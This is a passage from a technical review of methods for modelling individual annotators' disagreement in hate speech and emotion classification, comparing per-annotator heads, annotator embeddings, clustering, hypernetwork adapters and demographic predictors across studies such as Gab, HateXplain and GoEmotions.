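| Joy | 47.8 | 49.5 | 47.5 | 46.3 |
| Sadness | 49.2 | 50.4 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| Surprise | 41.0 | 39.0 | 39.4 | 40.2 |

With all 82 annotators included, the heads did worse on four of the six emotions. Twenty-nine annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training data, and six of those had fewer than 100. The emotions are also rare, with annotators marking fear in 1.6 per cent of comments on average and joy in 4.0 per cent. At 1.6 per cent, an annotator with 1,000 labels supplies about 16 examples of fear, and one with 100 supplies one or two. Some heads had no positive examples, and such a head can most easily learn to output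 "no" every time.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues then kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels. The heads then scored higher on four of the six emotions, which the researchers take as a sign that the design works when each head has enough data. But all four leads are smaller than one point, and most of the scores vary by two to six points between repetitions. Averaged over the six emotions, removing the annotators with fewer labels reduced the heads' deficit from 0.8 points to 0.04 but did not put them ahead.

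### Disagreement between heads as a sign of uncertainty

The variance of the heads' outputs also estimates how contested a post is. If k of n heads output "hateful", the variance is k(n − k)/n². It is 0 when all the heads agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. With 18 heads, a split of 16 to 2 gives 0.10.

On the Gab data, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that this variance correlated with the variance of the annotators' real labels better than two standard estimates did: the baseline's output probability and Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout runs the model many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output changes. The heads' variance also correlated better on GoEmotions, except for joy in the full dataset.

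Separate outputs may not be necessary for predicting disagreement, however. The researchers also trained a single-output model to predict the amount of disagreement directly, without using annotator IDs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the real disagreement, similar to that of the separate outputs.

The variance averaged 0.049 when the heads' vote was correct and 0.170 when it was wrong. Most of that difference comes from easy, harmless posts. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) count 2,599 Gab posts with the majority label "hateful" in *Beyond Majority Voting*, about 9 per cent of the corpus. The middle column below gives approximate numbers calculated from that count and the heads' precision and recall.

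| Outcome of the heads' vote | Posts per 1,000 | Mean variance |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless post, correctly passed | 867 | 0.040 |
| Harmless post, wrongly called hateful | 39 | 0.199 |
| Hateful post, correctly found | 56 | 0.140 |
| Hateful post, missed | 38 | 0.141 |

For hateful posts, the variance is the same whether the heads detected or missed them. The variance is more useful when the model labels a post "not hateful", since missed hateful posts have a much higher variance than truly harmless ones. The averages don't support Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' stronger claim that an uncertain "not hateful" is very likely to be a miss. If only one in twenty of the 867 harmless posts had a high variance, those 43 posts would outnumber all 38 misses. The variance could still help a platform choose posts for a human moderator, who would find more missed hateful posts among the uncertain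 ones than in a random sample.

### The HateXplain test of 2026

The heads performed less well in a later test on another hate speech dataset, *HateXplain*. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab and had 253 crowd workers label them as hate speech, offensive or normal, with three workers per post. They set aside 919 posts on which all three workers chose different labels.

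In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo trained three BERT models on these data. One learned from majority labels and one from soft labels. The third had 106 heads, one for each annotator with at least 50 training posts. They measured each model's accuracy as the share of posts on which its answer matched the majority label.

| Test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | 106 heads |
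|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.688 |
| Unanimous | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Disputed | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Disputed, majority "hate speech" | 0.743 | 0.730 | 0.760 |
| Disputed, majority "offensive" | 0.454 | 0.462 | 0.245 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the heads did better on posts where the annotators agreed and worse where they disagreed. The fall from 0.579 to 0.545 equals 32 posts out of 950. The study reports no significance test for it, and chance could produce a difference of that size. The fall from 0.454 to 0.245 on disputed offensive posts equals 78 posts out of 372, far more than chance in the choice of test posts would explain.

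The other figures in the table imply that accuracy on disputed posts with the majority label "normal" rose from about 0.57 to about 0.71, so the heads did not get worse on disputed posts in general. They seem to have largely stopped predicting "offensive" for disputed posts, which lowered accuracy in that class and raised it somewhat in the other two.

The model with heads was also less confident when it was wrong. On disputes purely between "hate speech" and "offensive", its average confidence in wrong answers was 0.495, against 0.710 for the majority-label model and 0.648 for the soft-label model. Muhumuza and colleagues treat this as better calibration, but part of the difference comes from averaging heads that disagree. If half the heads give "hate speech" a probability of 0.90 and the other half give it 0.05, the average is 0.475, even though every head is nearly certain. And low confidence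 in wrong answers is good calibration only if the model is more confident in its right ones.

### Where the HateXplain annotators disagree

Nearly half of the training posts (48.7 per cent) had at least one dissenting label. Muhumuza and colleagues argue that the disputes concentrate at the boundary between hate speech and offensive language. Of the 950 disputed test posts, 405 (42.6 per cent) had only those two labels. But in the other 57.4 per cent, at least one annotator had called the post normal, so most disputes were about whether the post was harmful at all.

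The study supports its figure of 42.6 per cent with a highly significant chi-square test. The test compares how often annotators disputed posts in each class: 67.9 per cent of offensive posts, 50.5 per cent of hate speech and 35.5 per cent of normal posts. (The posts in these classes add up to 1,924, although the study gives the size of the test set as 1,892.) The high rate for offensive posts is unsurprising because "offensive" is the middle category, so an annotator who is a little stricter than the others will choose "hate speech" and one who is a little more lenient will choose "normal".

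To find out whether carelessness could explain the boundary disputes, Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words that annotators had highlighted to justify a label of hate speech or offensive. For each pair of annotators, they divided the number of words that both had highlighted by the number that at least one had, a measure called Jaccard similarity. Among pairs with different labels, 58.2 per cent had a similarity of at least 0.5, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. The average was 0.586 for pairs with different labels and 0.568 for pairs with the same label, which is not a significant difference. The researchers conclude that the annotators noticed the same things but placed the boundary between the labels differently.

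The way Mathew and colleagues collected the highlights weakens this conclusion. Workers highlighted words only after a majority had called the post hateful or offensive, and they did so to justify the final label, not their own. Someone else sometimes did the highlighting because the original annotator was unavailable. The posts are also only about 23 words long, and workers highlighted five or six of those words. A slur is an obvious word to highlight whichever label a worker prefers, and even a worker who carelessly chose the wrong category could highlight it.

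Annotators agree only slightly more on the highlights than on the labels. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for highlights and 0.42 for labels, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

There is also some direct evidence of mistakes. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts on which a model had contradicted the HateXplain label. They found problems with 335 of the labels, such as "normal" on posts that insulted people for their identity. The rate for the whole dataset is probably much lower, since they reviewed only these contradicted labels. But some of the dissent a head would have to learn in HateXplain is likely to be error.

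### Why the Gab and HateXplain results differ

The most obvious difference is the amount of data per head. Gab annotators labelled 4,807 posts each on average. In HateXplain, 253 workers produced about 60,000 labels, or roughly 240 each. An annotator who barely qualified for a head had 50 training posts, perhaps 14 of them offensive. A head with so few examples will tend to predict the more common classes, and "offensive" is the rarest of the three. That would explain both the collapse in performance on offensive posts and the low confidence.

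Each head's task is harder with three classes than with two, but good results are still possible. Belay and colleagues tested heads on African-language datasets whose labels are "hate", "abuse" and "neutral". The scores are macro F1 against majority labels, and the last column is the total number of labels divided by the number of annotators.

| Language | Majority-label model | A head per annotator | A head per cluster | Labels per annotator |
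|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 71.6 | 71.5 | 72.5 | 1,300 |
| Igbo | 83.7 | 88.2 | 84.0 | 2,200 |
| Oromo | 64.6 | 61.9 | 71.9 | 2,200 |
| Somali | 50.4 | 61.9 | 59.4 | 2,500 |
| Tigrinya | 67.8 | 73.3 | 71.1 | 2,300 |

Individual heads clearly beat the majority-label model in three languages, matched it in one and did worse in one. The annotators for these languages each supplied five to ten times as many labels as the HateXplain workers. Belay and colleagues also report a large gain on Gab, but their baseline there scored 47.4, about what a model would score by never predicting "hateful".

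The "head per cluster" column shows the results of their remedy for sparse data. They grouped the annotators into three clusters based on how often each pair agreed, then trained one head per cluster on its pooled labels. This helped in Amharic and Oromo but hurt in the other three languages. Clustering helped the ensemble more consistently, with clusters beating individuals in four of the five languages, as expected given that the ensemble suffers most from a lack of data. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) pools annotators by demographic group instead.

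Muhumuza and colleagues also combined the heads differently. They averaged the probabilities of all 106 heads and attributed this rule to the 2021 study, which took a majority vote. The two rules can give different labels. For example, if two heads each give "offensive" 0.45 and "hate speech" 0.40, and a third gives "offensive" 0.05 and "hate speech" 0.90, the majority vote is "offensive", but "hate speech" has the higher average, 0.57 to 0.32. Averaging gives more weight to confident heads, which may work against the middle of three ordered classes. Muhumuza and colleagues didn't try voting, so the effect of averaging on their results is unknown.

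Small datasets have caused trouble for heads as well. Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023), in *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, adapted the design for a competition on modelling disagreement. On all four datasets it did worse than an ordinary BERT classifier:

| Dataset | Training items | Annotators | F1, ordinary BERT | F1, heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about Brexit, hate speech | 784 | 6 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
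| Arabic tweets, misogyny (ArMIS) | 657 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Conversations with chatbots, abuse | 2,398 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Tweets on three US topics, offensiveness | 6,592 | 819 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

Separate heads had little chance of working on the last dataset, since its annotators contributed anywhere from 1 to 1,988 labels and most of them do not appear in all three of its parts (training, development and test). The poor result on ArMIS is more surprising. Its three annotators labelled every tweet and describe themselves as a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman, so their differences should be easy to learn. Vitsakis and colleagues suspect that 657 tweets were too few, and that summing the heads' losses also hurt, because heads that pull the encoder in opposite directions can hold back its training. An extra hidden layer improved the results on ArMIS.

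Counting only the heads of the annotators who had labelled each post made the results worse on the two datasets with missing labels, even though it should make the predicted vote more comparable with the real one.

Results with annotator heads also depend on how they are implemented. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' report on the competition, describes two teams that used them with very different results. On the Brexit tweets, Vitsakis and colleagues had a cross-entropy of 0.756 and an F1 of 55.8. The other team's cross-entropy was far worse at 2.992, but its F1 was far better at 81.8. Both F1 scores were below the 84.2 that a system would get by always choosing the more common label.

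### Does each head predict its own annotator?

Almost all of these scores compare the heads' combined output with a majority label, so they would stay the same if someone swapped the annotators' names on the trained heads.

Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, scored each head against its own annotator's labels on three datasets. They also scored a model that makes the same prediction for every annotator of a given text. They calculated macro F1 in two ways. The per-annotator score averages each annotator's macro F1, so every annotator counts equally. The pooled score is calculated over all the individual labels together, so annotators who labeled more texts count for more.

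| Dataset | Labels per annotator | Per-annotator F1, one answer for all | Per-annotator F1, heads | Pooled F1, one answer for all | Pooled F1, heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 60 | 66.8 | 61.9 | 72.0 | 74.2 |
| Irony | 192 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 60.2 | 66.8 |
| Toxic tweets | 35 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 72.0 | 77.7 |

On all three datasets, the model with a separate head for each annotator did better than the model with one answer for all annotators by the pooled score, but worse by the per-annotator score. Against majority labels, the two models did about equally well. Mokhberian and colleagues attribute the poor per-annotator scores to undertrained heads for people with few labels. On the offensive tweets, accuracy was indeed clearly lower for the quarter of annotators with the fewest labels than for the rest, by 0.14 with separate heads and by 0.03 with one answer for all.

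That can't be the whole explanation, because the irony annotators all labelled about the same amount and the same reversal appears in their data. A head may have learned little more than how often its annotator chooses "ironic". This helps the pooled score by separating annotators who choose it often from those who rarely do, but not the per-annotator score, where a head that always predicts its annotator's most common label gets a macro F1 below 50.

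Annotators who often disagree with the majority did benefit. Mokhberian and colleagues compared the model's accuracy for the quarter of annotators who agreed least with the majority to its accuracy for everyone else. When the model predicted the same label for all annotators, the gap between the two groups was 0.14 on the offensive tweets and 0.20 on the toxic ones. With a separate output for each annotator, the gap shrank to 0.07 and 0.04. On the irony data, it shrank only from 0.14 to 0.12.

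In *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024), a model with a single output layer that received the annotator's ID as an extra input token outperformed separate heads even at predicting individual labels, by 1.9 to 6.2 points of F1. On GoEmotions, where the 2021 study had attributed its mixed results to sparse annotators, the heads scored lower on all six emotions, by 1.0 to 2.9 points.

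## Annotator embeddings learned from past labels

In crowdsourced datasets, most annotators supply too few labels to train their own classification head. Mokhberian and colleagues used a dataset of offensive tweets with 819 annotators, who each gave 60 labels on average. That is one label for every 26 parameters in a BERT head. Belay and colleagues mention a hate speech dataset with more than 8,000 annotators.

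Annotator embeddings avoid this problem by giving everyone the same output layer. Alongside the post, the model receives a list of numbers that stands for the annotator. Xu and Jurgens write the general form as

p(label | post i, annotator j) = softmax(φ(h_i, e_j)),

where h_i is the shared encoder's list of numbers for the post, e_j is the annotator embedding, and φ is a learned function that turns the two into a score for each label. They trace the idea in subjective language tasks to a 2021 study by Jan Kocoń and colleagues.

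### How a model learns and uses an embedding

The embeddings are rows in a table, one for each annotator ID, and they usually start with random values. For each label, the training program looks up the row of the annotator who gave it, computes a prediction and adjusts the row to reduce the loss. It also adjusts the encoder and the output layer, which all annotators share.

With two labels, a single score z is again enough, and it is positive when "hateful" is the more likely label. There are three simple ways to combine the post and the annotator:

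- Add them: z = w·(h + e) + b.
- Concatenate them, which means joining the two lists end to end: z = w_h·h + w_e·e + b.
- Multiply them: z = h·(Me) + b, where M is a learned matrix shared by all annotators.

The sum expands to w·h + w·e + b. The annotator's contribution, w·e, is the same number for every post, as is w_e·e in the concatenated version. So even an embedding of 768 numbers only sets the annotator's threshold for labeling a post hateful.

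Adding a hidden layer with a non-linear function removes this restriction, as does inserting the embedding at the bottom of the encoder, so that later layers mix it with the words of the post. Multiplication also removes it, because the product Me is a set of weights specific to the annotator, much like a head. But if e has ten numbers, those weights can only be combinations of ten patterns that all annotators share.

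### Differences in threshold and differences by topic

Suppose annotators R and S agree about which posts are worse, but R applies the label "hateful" more readily. A model can give each post a severity score, then add 1 for R and subtract 1 for S.

| Post | Severity | Probability that R says "hateful" | Probability that S says "hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | −3 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
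| Borderline | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Clearly hateful | 3 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The model predicts different labels only for the borderline post, and one number per annotator is enough.

Now suppose T labels insults to women hateful but not insults to immigrants, and U does the reverse. Let s_w and s_m be the severity scores of insults to women and to immigrants, and let t and u be the annotators' bias terms. T's labels require s_w + t > 0 and s_m + t < 0, so s_w must be greater than s_m. U's labels require s_m to be greater than s_w. Both can't be true, so the model can get at most three of the four labels right.

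Multiplying the comment's value by the annotator's embedding solves this, still with one number per annotator. If insults to women have the value 2 and insults to immigrants have the value −2, and T's embedding is 1 and U's is −1, all four products have the right signs.

A bias term can't change the order in which a model ranks posts. If annotator T has a lower threshold than annotator U, the model has to predict that T will label a post hateful whenever it predicts that U will.

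### Annotators with few labels

An annotator with only ten labels may look unusual by chance, so researchers regularise the embeddings by adding a penalty to the loss that grows with embedding size. An embedding of zero leaves only the shared part of the model, so the penalty pulls the predictions for each annotator towards the average.

The simplest case has a single bias term for each annotator, a squared-error loss and a penalty of λe_j². The best value is then

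e_j = d_j × n_j / (n_j + λ),

where n_j is the annotator's number of labels and d_j is the average difference between those labels and the shared prediction. With λ = 20, the model keeps a third of the observed difference for someone with 10 labels, three quarters for someone with 60 and 98 per cent for someone with 1,000.

Statisticians call this partial pooling, and Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful models of disagreement use some form of it. The same penalty would work less well on an ordinary head because it would pull the weights and constant toward zero. A head with all of these at zero gives every post a probability of one half, regardless of how the average annotator would label it.

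### Gains in predicting individual labels

The main systems date from 2022 and 2023 and use encoders of about BERT's size. Mokhberian and colleagues proposed AART (Annotator Aware Representations for Texts) as an alternative to heads. It adds the annotator embedding to the encoder's output and passes the sum to one fully connected layer. If that layer is linear, as their description suggests, AART can represent differences between annotators only as different thresholds.

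Its loss combines the usual cross-entropy, a penalty on the length of the embeddings and a contrastive term, which pulls two annotators' embeddings together when they gave a text the same label and pushes them apart when they didn't. For a pair j and j′ who agreed, the contrastive term is

−log [exp(−‖e_j − e_j′‖²/τ) / Σ_k exp(−‖e_j − e_k‖²/τ)],

where k runs over j′ and the annotators who disagreed with j, and τ is a constant. On post 1 of the invented matrix, A and B said "hateful" and D did not. If all three embeddings are equally far apart, the term for A and B is 0.69. If A and B coincide and D is at a squared distance of 2, it falls to 0.13 (with τ = 1).

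AART did better than per-annotator heads where annotators had few labels. On the offensive tweets, its per-annotator macro F1 was 69.7, 7.8 points above the heads and 2.9 above the model that gives one answer for everyone. On the toxic tweets it was 71.1, 4.5 points above the heads and 2.5 above the single-answer model. AART also had the highest pooled score on both datasets. On the irony data, where each annotator had about 190 labels, AART was roughly level with the heads on the pooled score and 2.4 points ahead on the per-annotator score. Without the contrastive term, its irony results varied widely between runs. When scored against majority labels, the full AART model was within about a point of the other two models on every dataset.

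To find out what the embeddings capture, Mokhberian and colleagues added 16 artificial annotators to each dataset, eight who always voted with the majority and eight who always voted against it. The embeddings of the two groups were clearly separated, and those of the real annotators also separated by how often they agreed with the majority.

The model that gives one answer for everyone was trained on majority labels, so part of AART's lead over it may come from training on every label. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) included the missing control, a text-only model trained on all the individual labels without annotator IDs. It tested two kinds of embedding, both inserted at the bottom of the encoder. The annotator embedding is a vector learned for each ID. The "annotation embedding" is the average of learned vectors for the labels that the person gave to other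 posts. With only two labels, this average depends only on how often the person chose "offensive".

The model gives both embeddings weights that depend on the post. The weight for the annotator embedding e is (W_s s)·(W_a e), where s is the average of the post's word embeddings and W_s and W_a are learned matrices. The annotator's influence can therefore vary in strength, or even reverse, from post to post.

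Deng and colleagues tested both embeddings with six encoders on the offensive tweets. The annotation embedding raised accuracy over the text-only model by only 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points, and the annotator embedding lowered it with four of the six encoders. The gains were much larger on a sentiment dataset with five labels and 1,481 annotators, where both embeddings together raised BERT's accuracy from 47.1 to 64.6 per cent.

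The annotation embedding also has a possible flaw, because during training its average leaves out the label the model is trying to predict. If an annotator called three of ten posts offensive, the other nine labels include two "offensive" ones when the missing label is "offensive" and three when it isn't. A model that also has the annotator's ID could learn to infer the missing label from this difference, which disappears in testing. This may be one reason using both embeddings sometimes did worse than using either alone.

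*Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* also uses an annotator embedding, added as an extra input token, and reports larger gains from it. The table gives macro F1 with and without the token.

| Dataset | Individual labels, text only | Individual labels, with token | Majority labels, text only | Majority labels, with token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab Hate Corpus | 68.5 | 76.5 | 67.5 | 69.7 |
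| Offensive tweets | 73.0 | 77.7 | 79.8 | 80.6 |
| Tweets about Brexit | 68.6 | 77.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 |
| Abusive conversations | 85.9 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.8 |
| ArMIS | 61.7 | 62.1 | 65.3 | 62.1 |

The token mostly improves predictions of individual labels, as expected if it records differences between annotators. It is less certain that the token works better than heads, because the heads used a different encoder.

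Accuracy depends heavily on how the annotator ID is given to the model. When Deng and colleagues put the ID in front of the tweet as text, BERT's accuracy fell from 75.1 to 64.8 per cent. The tokenizer probably splits such an ID into digits that many annotators share, whereas a dedicated token has its own embedding.

### Embeddings built from topics

An embedding can also come from a separate model of the annotator's past labels. *AnnoBERT* (Yin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) uses collaborative topic regression, a method from recommendation systems that finds topics in a collection of texts and estimates each user's preference for each topic from their past ratings. Here the ratings are hate speech labels, so each of the ten numbers in an annotator's embedding represents their sensitivity to one topic. T and U differ in this kind of sensitivity.

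AnnoBERT averages the embeddings of the annotators who gave a post the same label, joins the average to BERT's output and passes the result through six more layers. In training, the input also includes the label, written as a word such as "misogynistic". The researchers hoped this would teach the model to associate annotators with their choices. It could also teach the model to copy the label from the input, and it isn't obvious why that doesn't happen. In testing, the model receives the post and its annotators' embeddings and predicts the merged label. A platform would have to decide whose embeddings to supply for a new post, since nobody has labelled it yet.

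One test used 6,124 Reddit posts, 512 of them misogynistic, labelled by six trained annotators. Macro F1 rose from 66.3 with plain BERT to 69.3, and recall on the misogynistic posts rose from 30 to 37 per cent. In the test set of 1,231 posts, the model found about seven more misogynistic posts and raised about eight more false alarms. On Dynabench, a larger and more balanced set of posts written to fool classifiers, the gain was only 0.2 points.

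Yin and colleagues report a larger gain on disputed posts, 5.1 points compared with 3.1 overall. But annotators disagreed about every misogynistic post in the test set, so the disputed subset contains all of those posts and leaves out only 1,061 harmless posts that annotators agreed on.

The source of the embedding mattered more. When the researchers replaced the topic embeddings with ordinary ones learned from IDs, macro F1 on the Reddit posts was 66.4, no better than plain BERT. On Dynabench it was 64.8, compared with 76.0 for BERT. All these scores use merged labels, so they don't measure how well any of the embeddings predict individual annotators' labels.

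### Grouping annotators who label alike

An older approach puts annotators into a few groups, which is like using an embedding that can take only two or three values. Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, tried every way of splitting the annotators in two and chose the split with the highest polarisation, a measure based on agreement within each group and overall. They then trained one BERT model on each group's majority-vote labels. A third classifier, "Inclusive", labels a post hateful if either model does.

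The method needs no information about the annotators except their labels, but it becomes impractical when there are many of them. There are 15 ways to split five annotators into two groups, and 131,071 ways to split 18.

The table compares the inclusive classifier with one trained on the majority label of all annotators. The scores are for the harmful class, multiplied by 100.

| Tweets | Precision, all annotators | Recall, all annotators | F1, all annotators | Precision, inclusive | Recall, inclusive | F1, inclusive |
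|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 81.2 | 71.1 | 75.6 | 66.5 | 93.9 | 77.8 |
| Racism | 85.2 | 19.4 | 31.2 | 53.2 | 61.2 | 54.2 |
| Homophobia (Italian) | 41.5 | 23.1 | 27.3 | 30.2 | 50.2 | 36.7 |

A classifier that labels a post hateful when either of two models does will find more hateful posts and raise more false alarms, whatever the groups represent. Lowering the baseline's threshold might have had a similar effect. The racism result is also based on only about 20 racist tweets in the test set. The best evidence for the grouping itself is that one group's model reached an F1 of 80.2 on sexism, higher than both the baseline and the inclusive classifier.

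Belay and colleagues assigned annotators to heads by clustering, which can handle more people than an exhaustive search. They calculated kappa for each pair of annotators on the posts both had labelled, then ran a standard clustering algorithm with 1 minus kappa as the distance. On the Gab Hate Corpus, three cluster heads had a macro F1 of 73.6, compared with 71.9 for 18 individual heads. Both scores varied by almost three points between runs, and the figure for individual heads came from another study, so the difference may mean little. Clustering also requires annotators to have labelled enough of the same posts, because two people who share only a few can have a high or low kappa by chance.

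### Adapters generated from an embedding

More recent work lets the embedding change the encoder itself. In *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025) start with a frozen RoBERTa model, which is similar to BERT, and modify it with low-rank adapters. An adapter replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where A and B are much smaller matrices. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 numbers, while A and B with a rank of 2 have 3,072 in total.

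Training a separate set of adapters for each person would require about 660,000 parameters per annotator, or 540 million for 819 people. Ignatev and colleagues instead train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights. It takes an annotator embedding and a layer embedding and produces the A and B for that annotator and layer. It has about 5.6 million trainable parameters, compared with about 125 million for AART, and each new annotator adds little more than one embedding.

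Because the adapters change how the encoder processes words, this design can represent how annotators differ by topic. The table compares it with AART's published scores. The last two columns give the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement on each text.

| Dataset | Per-annotator F1, AART | Per-annotator F1, adapters | Pooled F1, AART | Pooled F1, adapters | Disagreement, AART | Disagreement, adapters |
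|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 69.7 | 70.2 | 77.4 | 78.1 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Irony | 59.7 | 53.2 | 66.2 | 65.1 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Toxic tweets | 71.1 | 73.8 | 80.0 | 76.2 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The adapters predicted disagreement better on all three datasets, but their F1 scores were mixed. On the Brexit tweets, which have only six annotators, their pooled F1 was 58.3 and varied by almost ten points between runs, while a text-only model scored 64.6. So the extra flexibility hasn't clearly improved predictions of individual annotators' labels, although the adapters do save memory.

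The system is also slower than an ordinary classifier, processing about one batch every four seconds instead of four batches a second. It is sensitive to its training settings, and with less dropout or a higher learning rate, it often ended up predicting only the most common label.

### Unseen annotators

The embedding table has no row for an annotator who wasn't in the training data. Because annotator IDs are arbitrary, a new row's values are meaningless until training on that person's labels adjusts them. Ignatev and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents their system from making predictions for unseen annotators.

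One fallback for new annotators is to average all the embeddings. *Identifying Chinese Opinion Expressions with Extremely-Noisy Crowdsourcing Annotations* (2022) does this to approximate an expert's judgement, using an earlier system that also generates adapters from annotator embeddings. But every new annotator then gets the same prediction, which defeats the purpose of having embeddings.

Deng and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy on unseen annotators by training on 70 per cent of the annotators and testing on the rest. On the offensive tweets, the text-only model was 74.9 per cent accurate, and the versions with embeddings were between 73.6 and 74.2 per cent accurate. They fairly describe the decrease as minimal on most datasets, but the embeddings no longer gave an advantage. On the sentiment data, the model with both embeddings scored 37.9 per cent, well below the text-only model's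 43.9.

For a new annotator, Ignatev and colleagues suggest borrowing the embedding of the most similar known annotator, perhaps someone of the same age or background. The other option is to collect some labels from the new annotator and train only their embedding, keeping the rest of the model frozen. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025), a study of emotion recognition in speech, describes earlier work in which this second approach was effective for held-out annotators from the same dataset.

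The number of labels needed depends on what the embedding represents and which posts the new annotator labels. If it represents only a threshold, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(Σ q(1 − q)), where q is the shared model's probability of "hateful" for each post. Sixteen borderline posts with q = 0.5 give a standard error of 0.5, small enough to distinguish R from S, whose bias terms differ by 2. Reaching the same standard error with clearly harmless posts, at q = 0.02, would take about 200 labels. An embedding that also represents topics would need borderline posts on each topic.

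Published results give only a rough guide for hate speech. In *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, the benefit of more labels per annotator levelled off on most datasets after a couple of hundred, but those annotators were part of the original training. *Cost-Efficient Subjective Task Annotation and Modeling through Few-Shot Annotator Adaptation* (Golazizian, Ziabari and colleagues, 2024) proposes a two-stage method of collecting labels and training a model, designed to predict each annotator's labels well at the lowest possible labelling cost.

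Meta-learning may further reduce the number of labels needed from a new annotator. It trains a model on many small adaptation tasks so that the model can adapt to a new one from a few examples. *Meta-PerSER* (2025) adapted to unseen annotators of emotional speech from a few labels each and beat ordinary fine-tuning, but leaves hate speech to future work.

A new annotator's labels can also be summarised in words instead of a list of numbers. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) uses a language model to describe the values that a person's example labels seem to reflect, and a second model to predict further labels from that description. The descriptions kept at least 70 per cent of the useful information in the examples. Annotators can also read and object to these descriptions, which they can't do with an embedding.

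## Demographics and attitudes as predictors of an annotator's label

A model with annotator embeddings has no information about a person who hasn't labelled anything yet. A short questionnaire could provide some if people with similar backgrounds or beliefs label posts alike. They do to some degree, but a clear difference between two groups may still be too small to help predict one person's label.

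### Which annotators find which posts toxic

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 crowd workers in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (dialects common among Black Americans) and five contained swearwords, with no overlap. The workers also reported their race, gender and politics and answered questions on seven attitudes. The table gives the correlation between each trait and a worker's average rating of the anti-Black posts.

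| Trait | Rating as offensive | Rating as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 |
| Belief in one correct English | −0.15 | −0.17 |

Race and gender had weaker effects. Black workers rated the anti-Black posts 0.30 standard deviations more offensive than white workers did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5), and women rated them 0.32 standard deviations more offensive than men did. Expressed as correlations, as in the table, these differences are about 0.10 and 0.16. Black and white workers did not differ significantly in how racist they considered the posts.

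Conservative and traditionalist workers, who found the anti-Black posts less offensive, found the swearing more offensive (correlations of 0.17 and 0.25). Workers with racist beliefs rated the posts in African American English as slightly more racist (0.09). Black and white workers rated these posts alike, which the researchers had not expected. So whether conservative annotators are more or less easily offended than others depends on the topic, as it did for annotators T and U in the previous section.

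In a second study, which was closer to ordinary dataset building, 173 workers rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Racist beliefs were again associated with lower ratings of anti-Black posts, but race, gender and politics had no significant association with them. However, conservative workers rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

These correlations overstate how well a questionnaire would predict a single label. They use each worker's average over five posts, which smooths out inconsistency, and even a correlation of −0.57 leaves two thirds of the variation in those averages unexplained. Some of the attitude questions are also very similar to the labeling task itself, since someone who doubts that hate speech does harm will probably rate a given example as less offensive.

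### Describing the annotator to the model

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, used this kind of information to estimate how the people a comment targets would rate it. Their data come from a toxicity dataset of 107,620 comments that Deepak Kumar and colleagues published in 2021. Five people rated each comment from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive), and each person rated about 20 comments. The method has four steps:

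1. A template turns the annotator's answers into sentences. Some give demographics, such as age, race, education and religion. Others give survey answers, such as which sites the person uses and whether they consider toxic comments a problem. These sentences go in front of the comment.
2. A RoBERTa model takes the combined text and predicts that annotator's rating. Each rating is a separate training example with a squared-error loss.
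3. A GPT-2 model, trained on another hate speech dataset, generates a list of the groups that the comment targets.
4. A program matches this list against the annotators' descriptions and collects the predicted ratings of those who belong to a targeted group.

The table shows the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and real values, so lower is better. The last column is for the variance among the ratings of one comment.

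| Input | Individual ratings | Average rating | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 | 0.49 | 1.16 |
| Text and annotator ID | 0.92 | 0.51 | 1.11 |
| Text and demographics | 0.79 | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Text and survey answers | 0.79 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Text, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

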